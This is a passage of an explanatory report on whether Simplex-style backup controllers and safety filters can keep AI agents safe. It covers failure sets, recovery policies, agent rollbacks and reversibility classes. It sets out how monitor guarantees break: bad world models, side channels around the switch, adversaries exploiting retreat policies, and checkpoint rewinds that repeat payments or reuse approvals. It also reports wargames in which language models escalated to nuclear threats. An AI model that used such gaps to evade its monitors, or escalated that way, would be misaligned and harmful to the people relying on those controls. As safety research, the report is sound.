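# Limits of backup controllers for open-ended and highly capable AI agents

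## How does a backup controller keep a system safe, and what does it need to know?

A backup controller takes over a machine when the main controller is about to cause it harm. Engineers use one when they want the performance of a main controller that they cannot fully check, such as a neural network or new flight software. The backup's only job is to keep the machine safe, and it stays idle until a third component detects that waiting any longer would be dangerous.

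The arrangement was developed for aircraft, vehicles and robots. It is also appealing for AI agents (AI systems that act for a user by running programs, spending money or writing to people), because nobody can fully check those either. Whether it would work for them depends on what a backup has to know to keep a system safe. For a physical machine, engineers get much of that knowledge from the laws of mechanics.

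### The Simplex architecture

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. The *task policy* pursues the assigned goal but is not trusted to be safe. The *recovery policy*, also called the backup or fallback, takes over to keep or restore safety without regard to the task. For each action the task policy proposes, a *monitor* checks whether the recovery policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the check fails, a switching rule hands control to the recovery policy. These four parts make up a *backup architecture*.

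The best-known version is Simplex, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They designed it for factories and defence systems that were running outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the whole operation. The usual protection was to run copies of the program on several computers and follow the majority, but that made upgrades harder. If one computer out of three was upgraded, the other two outvoted it, and if two were upgraded, a bug in the new version could bring the system down. Simplex lets the new software run while a trusted "safety unit" monitors the machine. For a demonstration, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran,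 adding any bugs they liked. The team reported that these changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

Some airliners divide control in the same way. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex software that Boeing wrote for that aircraft, its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary can handle. On fighter jets, an automatic system for avoiding the ground has pulled a student pilot out of a dive at about 9,000 feet while his instructor was still shouting at him over the radio to recover. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds an underlying Simplex layer to vehicles, drones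 and robots that use large pretrained models.

### A car and a queue of traffic

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary queue, with no room to steer around it. The recovery policy brakes as hard as the car can, at 8 m/s², so the stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for a ground rover whose backup only brakes. Engineers can certify this backup for every state in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

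The car is enough to define the terms that matter:

- The **failure set** contains the states that the system must never reach. Here, those are the states in which the car has run into the queue.
- The **safe set** contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set for ever. At 20 m/s, that means 25 m or more of clear road.
- The **fallback-safe set** is the part of the safe set from which the particular recovery policy on board succeeds. If its designers had it brake at only 5 m/s² to spare the passengers, it would need 40 m. A car 30 m from the queue would then be inside the safe set and outside the fallback-safe set: a better driver could save it, and this backup could not.
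- The **point of no return** is the moment after which no available policy can avoid failure. The car passes it when the gap drops below 25 m at 20 m/s.

At the point of no return, the car still has almost 25 m of empty road in front of it and nobody has been hurt, so a monitor that waits for the first sign of damage acts too late. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, compares waiting that long to stopping a car just before it hits the wall.

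The monitor has to act earlier still, because switching takes time. If the handover takes half a second, the car travels another 10 m at full speed before it starts braking, so the monitor must decide by 35 m. The decision also depends on what the task policy proposes. Suppose switching is instant, the monitor checks every half second, and the task policy proposes to accelerate at 4 m/s² until the next check. The car would cover 10.5 m and reach 22 m/s, from which it needs 30.25 m to stop. The monitor should therefore refuse that action at any distance below 40.75 m, although it could let the car keep a constant speed at any distance of 35 m or more.

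### Measuring whether rescue is still possible

Sha and colleagues measured safety as the shortest distance between the states of normal operation and the "mishap states" in which something gets damaged. This distance doesn't account for whether the system can still stop, but control theorists have a quantity that does.

Let z be the state of the system and let ℓ(z) be its margin, a number that is negative exactly when z lies in the failure set. For the car, the margin is the distance to the queue. The *safety value function* is then

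V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(zₜ) ],

where zₜ is the state that the system reaches after t steps if it starts at z and follows π. In words: for each policy, find the worst moment of the future that it leads to, then take the policy whose worst moment is least bad.

At 30 m from the queue, full braking stops the car 5 m short of it, so V = 5. At 20 m, the car would need 5 m more to stop and would hit the queue at about 9 m/s even under full braking, so V = −5, though the margin at that moment is still 20 m. Because V is calculated for the best available policy, a negative value means that under every policy the margin becomes negative at some point, and the controller can no longer avoid failure. The states with V ≥ 0 make up the safe set.

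To account for other people, *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) adds an imaginary opponent who picks the worst human behaviour that the designers consider possible. The paper aims to bring these tools from control engineering to AI systems that interact with people. The value becomes a maximum over the AI's policies of a minimum over human behaviour and time. If the queue might grow by 10 m while the car brakes, the value for a car 30 m away falls from 5 to −5. Designers therefore have to choose between wide bounds on human behaviour, which can produce a system that hardly moves, and narrow bounds, which give a guarantee that no longer holds once somebody does something unexpected.

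V also satisfies a recursion, which is used to compute it. Without the human opponent, the value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the highest value among the states the controller can reach in one step. An algorithm can apply this rule to the states repeatedly until the values stop changing, but it needs a model of how the system responds to each action to determine which state comes next.

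### The safety-filter theorem

Bajcsy and Fisac use this machinery to state a general theorem. Their *safety filter* has three parts: a recovery policy ρ, a monitor Δ and an intervention rule φ. The number Δ(z, a) is zero or more if ρ could still keep the system safe after action a in state z. The rule φ passes an action that survives this check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, for example the action that ρ would take. Write F for the failure set, H(z) for the human actions that the designers allow for in state z, and f for the *world model*, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. The theorem then runs:

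If Δ(z₀, ρ(z₀)) ≥ 0, then zₜ ∉ F for every t ≥ 0, where zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, φ(zₜ, aₜ), hₜ, oₜ),

for any actions aₜ that the task policy proposes and any human actions hₜ in H(zₜ). The last term, oₜ, is what the AI observes. Put plainly, a system that starts where the backup works will never reach failure, whatever the task policy does, as long as the monitor predicts correctly and people stay within the assumed bounds.

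Results of this kind follow from a short induction. At the start, the recovery policy can keep the system safe. At each later step, if the proposed action passes the check, the recovery policy can still keep the system safe from the next state. If the action fails the check, the recovery policy acts instead and can continue to keep the system safe. The system therefore stays safe indefinitely.

The theorem is strong in one respect, because it assumes nothing about the task policy, which may be buggy, badly trained or hostile. Sha gives the similar example of a hospital pump that delivers more morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump still has to be safe. The theorem also holds for any recovery policy, though with a bad one the filter has to intervene often and confine the system to the small region from which that policy succeeds.

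The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the monitor, and a single wrong prediction is enough to void it. For systems that learn about the world as they operate, Bajcsy and Fisac's recursion values the next state as an average over what the AI might observe. That average can be positive even when one possible observation leads to a state with no way out, so an unconditional guarantee would require the monitor to be right for every possible observation.

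The more serious limit is that z, which is the state of the world in a textbook problem, is the AI's internal state in Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, meaning its running representation of the situation. F is the set of internal states in which the AI assesses that failure may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish this from the true failure set, which concerns the world and the person in it and which the AI may be unable to observe. If the car's radar reports 60 m of clear road when there are 20, the filter can satisfy the theorem right up to the crash. They also expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned components will allow only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare events with dramatic consequences.

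### Why the backup is usually the simpler of the two

The theorem does not require the recovery policy to be simple. The original design uses a simple one because somebody has to establish from which states the backup succeeds, and for a very complex program that may be impossible. Sha calls his principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and explains it with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or remove any. A timer limits how long it can run, and a quick check tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is then always correct, even if the fast program is replaced by a person sorting by hand.

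A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Simplex instead checks the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command if the backup controller can keep the system safe from that state.

Foo's slides also report a budget argument, which assumes that reliability falls exponentially as complexity rises relative to development effort. Splitting the money equally among three teams then makes each program so much less reliable that a majority vote among the three nearly always does worse than one well-funded program. On this model, the money is better spent on a small core that people can get right. Sha judges simplicity by more than size, and counts the 747's control laws as simple because they had been in use for over 25 years and engineers understood them well.

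Proving a backup safe in advance gets difficult quickly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that when the dynamics and the limits are linear, a standard optimisation yields both the backup and the switching rule, and that no such direct method exists when they are nonlinear. Their alternative drops the proof about the backup and checks its plans while the system runs:

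1. The task policy proposes a single command.
2. The recovery policy writes a whole plan that begins with this command.
3. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if it stays within the limits for ever, with the last command repeating indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, the system carries out its first command, which is the task policy's own, and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the plan already in store.

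The system replaces its current checked plan only with another plan that has passed the check, so it always has a safe plan available, even if the main and backup policies are both wrong.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16s flying at each other across a circle. The recovery policy was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, which they had adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two jets pass within 175 feet of each other. With the runtime check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the checked version kept the nearest pair 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less with the flights. In a four-aircraft case that both versions handled safely, the networks alone kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked version let them come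 within 1,600 feet, on paths much closer to their intended straight lines. These results are good evidence for the logic of the design, but weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the checks ran on the same F-16 model that generated the flights.

Black-Box Simplex therefore requires trust in the monitor and its model instead of the recovery policy. The system also has to start with a safe plan, which for the jets was to fly in clockwise circles forever. A monitor that rejects every new plan would count as correct but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the task policy keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and both the backup and the monitor are optimal, but these conditions are demanding. According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in the original Simplex never gave control back. Their design returns control once a simulation shows that no new takeover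 would follow within a set number of steps.

### What has to be in place

Someone must be able to define the failure set. For a pendulum or a car, one line of arithmetic is enough. Bajcsy and Fisac expand the set to include every violation of a person's critical needs, including financial ruin, and arithmetic does little to define those violations.

The monitor also needs the fallback-safe set, or at least a part that engineers are sure belongs to it. Foo's slides describe a method in which designers look for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the system's limits and that the system will never leave once the backup is in control. The edge of that ellipsoid becomes the switching line. Chemical plants often have no precise model, so engineers may have to map the region by experiment, which requires being able to approach its edge more than once.

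A backup controller also needs an accurate model of the system's dynamics. The figure of 25 m assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 4, so the car would need 50 m, and a monitor still using the old number would judge the car safe when it could no longer stop in time. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, makes this objection to Simplex, which copes with faulty software. A physical failure can change the dynamics, and the original design may not work for the damaged machine.

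The switch to the backup controller must leave enough time for the recovery, so engineers need a bound on how long the switch takes. Sha and colleagues proved one for a group of three computers that watch each other. Once a violation by the computer in charge is detectable, the other two remove that computer within two sampling periods. If the period is a tenth of a second, our car travels up to 4 m during that delay, and a designer can add this to the stopping distance.

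Finally, every effect of the task policy has to pass through the switch. In the 1995 design, the untrusted software could communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit, perhaps including its access to devices. Sha and colleagues call this a necessary condition for locking it in a safe state. The theorem builds the same condition into its notation, where the proposed action a enters the world model only inside φ. If the task policy had another connection to the engine, that assumption would fail, and the car could keep accelerating even if the backup braked at the right moment.

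## What is a safe state for an agent that works in software, business or negotiation?

When a car's backup controller takes over, it stops the car, and a stationary car stays safe without further control. A backup for a software agent needs an equivalent safe state. The obvious candidate is to stop the agent and do nothing more.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping isn't always safe, even for machines. An inverted pendulum falls over when its controller stops, and the simulated jets in the previous section had to fly in circles because a jet can't stop in mid-air. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that no response is safe for every robot. A robot that is balancing or carrying a load can do damage by stopping at once, so it may have to move to the state with the least risk for that task.

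Whether stopping is safe depends on what happens afterwards. Let zₜ be the state of the world t steps after the agent stops, and let ℓ be the safety margin, as before. Stopping in state z is safe if

V_stop(z) = min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(zₜ)

is zero or more. For a parked car the margin stays the same, so it is enough to check that the car is safe now. Around a software agent, other people and programs carry on, and the margin can shrink while the agent does nothing.

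Suppose an agent has signed a contract to deliver 500 chairs by Friday and has not ordered them yet. If it stops on Monday, nothing goes wrong until Friday, when its owner is in breach of contract. If the manufacturer needs two days, the point of no return is Wednesday, before any damage is visible. Stopping would be worse if the agent were a chatbot talking to someone in a suicidal crisis, because it could leave that person alone at the most dangerous moment. A better recovery policy is to hand the conversation to a trained human, provided one is available to answer.

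Bajcsy and Fisac give a milder example, in which a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave and start a fire. Saying nothing more would not prevent this, but adding a sentence about microwave-safe bowls might. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, so by their definition a system can fail by doing nothing.

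### Stopping halfway through a database migration

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' store credit in an old database, and an agent has to move all 100,000 accounts to a new one. Four servers process the shop's orders. The agent's plan has six steps:

| Step | The data if the agent stops here | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create an empty new database | Consistent, because the shop uses only the old database | Open |
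| 2. Copy the accounts in 100 batches of 1,000 | Consistent, because nothing uses the partial copy yet | Open |
| 3. Close the checkout, so that no balance can change, and copy the balances that changed during step 2 | Consistent | Closed |
| 4. Connect the four servers to the new database, one at a time | Consistent only while the checkout stays closed | Closed |
| 5. Reopen the checkout | Consistent, because all four servers use the new database | Open |
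| 6. Delete the old database | Consistent, but the shop can no longer go back to it | Open |

Stopping during step 1 or 2 only delays the work. If the agent stops during step 3 or 4, the data are fine but the shop cannot sell anything. At £2,000 of orders an hour, a stop at ten in the evening costs £20,000 in sales if no engineer notices until eight the next morning.

A recovery policy might therefore reopen the checkout to get the shop working again. This is safe in step 3, because all four servers still use the old database, which is complete. It is unsafe halfway through step 4, when two servers use the new database and two use the old one, because a customer with £50 of credit can spend it once through each pair. The recovery policy has to connect all four servers to the same database before it reopens the checkout. Either database will do until the first new order comes in, because both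 hold the same balances. After that, only the new database is up to date.

Databases can prevent some of these problems. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, so a crash in the middle of a batch does no harm. But an ordinary transaction covers only changes inside one database, and the four servers' connections are outside it.

The safe stopping points also depend on how the agent planned the work. If the agent had deleted each batch from the old database after copying it, to save disk space, stopping after batch 40 would have left 40,000 customers missing from the database that the shop uses. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed and brakes regardless of the task policy's plan, but in the migration the untrusted task policy's plan determines which states are safe to stop in, and the monitor has to identify them from that plan.

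### Saying what counts as failure

The monitor also needs a specification of which states to avoid. Each element of Bajcsy and Fisac's true failure set, which they call "privileged", pairs a state of the world with an internal state of the person, such as their beliefs and intentions. A pair belongs to the set if it violates one of the person's critical needs, for example through injury, social exclusion or psychological harm. The safety filter uses the inferred failure set, which is the AI's own assessment of when the system "may be in failure".

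The inferred failure set can include states that are not failures and omit states that are. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision directly, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may get no sign of how it affected the user. The inferred set then omits a real failure, and the filter does nothing about it.

Widening the inferred set to catch such cases creates a problem, because the AI's internal state is usually compatible with many possible states of the world and of the person. If "may be in failure" means that at least one of these is a failure, a chatbot that knows nothing about a new user would count as failing from the first message, and the safety-filter theorem could never apply. Designers would need a likelihood threshold, and harms below it would get through.

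Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to specify failure, sorted by whether a need is shared or individual and whether anyone has stated it.

*Factory rules* are shared needs that society decides on and designers write into the system. An early example is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to identify harmful, unethical or illegal responses. These rules do not cover what their designers did not foresee. For example, a rule against deleting customer data would allow an agent to reopen the checkout halfway through step 4.

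*Common sense* covers shared needs that people rarely state, such as not being electrocuted. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could extract these needs by prompting a language model, and they offer two GPT-4 answers as anecdotal evidence. GPT-4 correctly called a metal bowl in a microwave a hazard. When shown a conversation in which a chatbot talks a child through making popcorn, and asked whether the child might have come to harm, it listed the bowl's material, the lack of venting and the four-minute cooking time. The second answer suggests that such a failure set could become broad, since similar worries apply to much ordinary cooking. Common sense also leaves out local facts, such as the fact that a payroll program reads the old database every night.

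*Direct feedback*, in which users correct the system's outputs or label them as harmful, captures needs that a particular person states, such as a severe allergy. It misses needs that the person has not thought to mention, and for an allergy the first correction may come too late. It also misses the needs of people who never talk to the agent, such as the shop's customers.

*Need reading* means inferring a person's unstated needs from their behaviour. A future chatbot might notice that a topic distresses a user because of an undisclosed trauma. Need reading takes time, so it offers little protection to new users, and it misses distress that doesn't show in their behaviour.

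None of these methods settles what to do when two people's needs conflict. The shop's owner may want the checkout open as soon as possible, while a customer may care more that the balance is right.

### People disagree about good recoveries

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how an agent should act once it has caused harm. In their opening example, an agent installs a routine update from a vendor's official server, which attackers have taken over. The update adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that attack other systems. The agent could cut the network connection and kill the malicious process, roll back the update, restore the whole system from a backup, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change all the passwords. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects, and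 they lead to different end states. Li and colleagues therefore treat recovery as an optimisation problem in which the agent should choose, from the action sequences that end in a safe state, the one that people would rate highest.

To find out what people value, they had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From these explanations Li and colleagues drew eight criteria:

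- how much of the harm the plan addresses
- how well it keeps to the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly the agent can carry it out
- whether it prevents the same harm from happening again
- whether it avoids causing new harm
- how well it informs the people affected
- how far it respects the user's choices

They then collected 1,130 paired judgments from 230 people, who scored both plans on the eight criteria and said which they preferred. Overall, people favoured fast and narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less for long-term prevention. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health support scenarios, and speed mattered more in city traffic routing scenarios. The weights on addressing all the harm and on avoiding new harm did not reliably differ between settings.

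Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was only 0.15. Cohen's κ is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases in which the two people agree and c is the share expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If each plan wins half the time, c is 50%, and a κ of 0.15 means that the two people chose the same plan in 57.5% of cases.

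Li and colleagues interpret the low figure as real disagreement about values. Some of the disagreement could also be noise, because the scenarios were long and the two plans may often have been about equally good. Asking the same people again a week later would help separate the two explanations, because people with firm but different values would mostly repeat their earlier choices.

The study shows that a backup that always picks the plan with the highest average score will often pick one that a particular user would have rejected. It doesn't show that people disagree about which states are safe, because the judges only said which plan was better, and two people who disagree about that may both find either outcome acceptable. If people's limits do differ as much as their preferences, designers can restrict the safe set to states that everybody accepts, which leaves the backup fewer states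 to choose from, or give each user a separate safe set, which doesn't help when one action affects many people.

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access to systems, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. The agent gets either 15 or 50 steps per task. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good recovery involves deleting the message, checking who still has access, sharing the file in the right channel and telling the people concerned.

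Li and colleagues compared three systems on these tasks. The first was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone. In the other two, the same model wrote ten plans and a second model chose which one to carry out. The second model was either GPT-4.1, with the eight criteria in its instructions, or a much smaller model they had trained on the 1,130 human judgments. Human judges then compared what the systems did. The system with the trained chooser scored 120 points higher than Claude alone on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, which means that judges would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. The system with the written criteria scored 75 points higher than Claude alone, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 61%. The advantage was largest when the agent had only 15 steps.

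Choosing among several plans with people's preferences in mind therefore seems to help. It is less clear that training a chooser on human judgments works better than giving it written criteria, since the difference between the two was within the margin of error and an automated judge ranked them in the opposite order. The ratings also measure only which of two recoveries people preferred, and a preferred recovery can still leave damage behind.

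A more basic limit for backup controllers is that the study assumes something else has already detected the harm. Li and colleagues label every state as harmful or safe, as if a perfect detector existed, and in their planning prompt they tell the model that it has done something detrimental or dangerous. In the botnet example, detection is the difficult part, because each action looked safe to the agent at the time. A monitor in a backup architecture has an even harder job, since it has to predict the failure in time to avoid it.

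### Retreating from an opponent

In a negotiation, unlike in the shop, someone may gain if the recovery goes badly, so the safety of retreat depends on the other side. Suppose an agent is buying 1,000 parts that normally cost £10 each, and its owner's factory will lose £5,000 if they don't arrive by Friday. The recovery policy is to walk away from any price above £11. If a second supplier can deliver in time for £10, walking away is safe. If there is only one supplier and it insists on £14, walking away costs £5,000, while paying would have cost £4,000 more than usual. A policy of accepting the latest offer is worse, because a supplier who learns of it can name a high price and then trigger the backup.

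The safety-filter theorem relies on bounds on human behaviour, which are harder to choose when an opponent can study the recovery policy and change their behaviour in response. A rival in a negotiation may have good reason to act in the worst way possible for the agent, whereas pedestrians rarely do so around a robot. The bounds therefore have to cover everything that would be worth trying against the policy.

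In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides first announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models de-escalated only by reducing the level of violence, and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

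GPT-5.2 came closest to a policy of standing down. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

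GPT-5.2's earlier restraint then became dangerous for its opponents. In one twelve-turn game, Claude had a large territorial lead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

Payne's games are a harsh test of retreat, because every game had a winner and giving up territory helped the opponent. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame with a similar result. Five language models faced a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, including negotiation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

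Models look more restrained when nobody responds to their choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single multiple-choice questions drawn from 76 base scenarios about nuclear escalation. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" in 58% of its answers, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Models made nuclear threats more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model. These results are compatible with Payne's, because declining to escalate is not a concession, and no opponent can exploit it in a single question.

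The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. An engineer could hardly certify a recovery policy if its decision to retreat varied from run to run or with the language of the prompt.

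A conditional retreat, in which the agent stands down as long as the other side does too, might be harder to exploit. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time they suggested a similar approach, cooperation with conditions. But such a recovery policy cannot simply stop and wait, because it has to check whether the other side is keeping to the conditions and respond if it isn't.

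### Read-only access and other restricted modes

The main reply is that the backup could put the agent into a restricted mode instead of stopping it completely. In this mode, the agent could still look things up but could not change anything. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes restrictions of this kind as permanent limits. Its example is a diagnostic agent in a hospital that can read health records but cannot alter them or issue prescriptions. A clinician has to approve any change of treatment the agent recommends.

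A backup could impose the same limits when it takes over. This works well for reading and reporting tasks, such as searching the literature, reviewing code or summarising documents. The agent leaves no changes half-finished, and usually nothing gets worse while a person decides what to do next.

Read-only access prevents only the harms that come from changing things. Khan and colleagues warn that their hospital agent could leak identifiable patient data while summarising a case, even without permission to edit records. To prevent this, they limit which data the agent can read and which network addresses it can reach. A chatbot that can only talk can also cause harm by giving terrible advice.

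Restricted modes help much less when the agent has already started something that others depend on. With read-only access, the agent with the chair contract cannot order the chairs before Friday. A negotiator that can read offers but not answer them has in effect gone silent, and an agent that holds a falling investment cannot sell it. In the migration, the restriction is harmless during steps 1 and 2, but during steps 3 and 4 it leaves the checkout closed and removes the permissions the agent needs to reopen it.

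For such tasks, the recovery policy has to act before the restriction begins. In step 4, it would connect all four servers to one database, reopen the checkout and only then switch the agent to read-only access. It therefore needs permission to change the shop's live systems, and somebody has to make sure it uses this permission correctly no matter when it takes over.

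## Which actions of a software agent can be undone?

A recovery policy can reverse only some of the agent's actions, even if it has permission to change live systems. Computer scientists met this limit long before AI agents existed, when they designed programs that had to recover from crashes and databases that had to undo unfinished transactions.

### What a checkpoint cannot bring back

A program can recover from a crash by loading its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of its internal state. But loading a checkpoint doesn't undo anything the program has sent to the outside world since the checkpoint was saved. If a cash machine pays out £100, crashes, and reloads a checkpoint from a minute earlier, it loses the record of the withdrawal even though the customer has the money. This is called the *output-commit problem*.

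The usual remedy is to hold each message until the system has stored enough information that no crash can return it to a point before the message. The cash machine would permanently save the withdrawal before paying out. This keeps the records correct after a crash, but it does not help with a withdrawal that should never have happened. An agent is at least as likely to need to go back because of a mistake as because of a crash.

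Agents built on language models also weaken an older protection against duplicate actions. A bank can let callers attach a unique reference to each payment and ignore any second request with the same reference. An ordinary program that restarts from a checkpoint sends the identical request again, so the bank ignores it, but a language model writes a new request, which may carry a new reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then calls a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed answer, which crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again under a new reference, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none.

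Rewinding an agent can also restore old permissions. In another scenario, an agent gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and uses it. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after it got the approval, so it has the approval again and no record of using it, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. These tests were small, but Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of related faults from 12 agent frameworks, including one that sent emails twice.

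The proposed remedy keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent repeats a payment, the system returns the original response and no money moves. If the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. Nobody has tested this yet, and the second model could misjudge a call. Even a perfect version would only prevent the duplicate payment and would not reverse the first.

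### Compensating in reverse order

Database researchers developed a way to offset effects that they could not roll back. To keep a transaction all-or-nothing, a database may have to lock the data until the transaction ends, which is impractical for a task that takes days or involves several companies. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long task into short transactions T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each Tᵢ with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁ to offset the completed steps in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to groups of language-model agents. For example, when a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and train that other agents have already booked.

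Suppose an agent at a furniture shop has to update the price list, pay a printer £3,000 for a catalogue with the new prices, and email the list to 5,000 customers. It types £45 instead of £450 for a table, and somebody notices the mistake ten minutes after the email goes out.

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the price list | Put back the saved version | Nothing, if nobody has used or changed the file since |
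| Pay the printer | Ask for a refund | A delay, perhaps a fee, and perhaps a refusal |
| Email the customers | Send a correction | Customers have read the wrong price, and some have ordered |

A saga would send the correction, then request the refund, then repair the file. If the correction links to the price list, customers who click the link before the file is repaired will still find the table at £45. Reverse order suits compensations that exactly invert the original steps, but other compensations may need an earlier step to be repaired first. Chang and Geng record which operations depend on which, and use that record to work out the order of compensations.

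The table also shows two kinds of undoing. *Restoration* returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action, as with the file. *Compensation* is a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing all its effects, as with the refund and the correction. Chang and Geng describe the result of compensation as a return to the original state, but this is true of a cancelled hotel booking only if the hotel doesn't keep a deposit.

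The difference matters for a backup controller because compensation can leave a loss that isn't acceptable. If the shop's owner accepts losing the £50 refund fee, the recovery policy can still keep the system out of the failure set after the payment. If the owner needs the whole £3,000 for wages on Friday and refunds take a week, it can't. Whether a compensable action has crossed the point of no return therefore depends on whether somebody considers the remaining loss acceptable.

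### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, give three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The change to the price list meets all three conditions if the agent saved a copy, has permission to edit the folder, and made the change before anyone outside the shop could open the file. The payment does not meet the authority condition, because having a record of the old balance does not entitle the agent to take money out of the printer's account. The email no longer meets all three conditions once it reaches the first customer.

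A missing record is hard to replace. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) examines agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. It reports that when the experimenters restored a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent's results matched the original's as closely as repeated runs of the original matched each other. When they hid the old instructions and had a model write an undo from what it could still see, the undo scored about 0.16 lower than the saved copy, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The test covered only three such undos, all similar to one another. Restoring the saved copy also affected only the agent's future answers, since users already had its earlier ones.

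### Sorting actions into classes

From these conditions, Waghmare and Sufi build a scale of five "reversibility classes" that software can check before an agent acts. The examples here come from the furniture shop:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Read the price list |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then tell the owner | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
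| R2, compensable | A known further step with a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Book a van that costs £20 to cancel |
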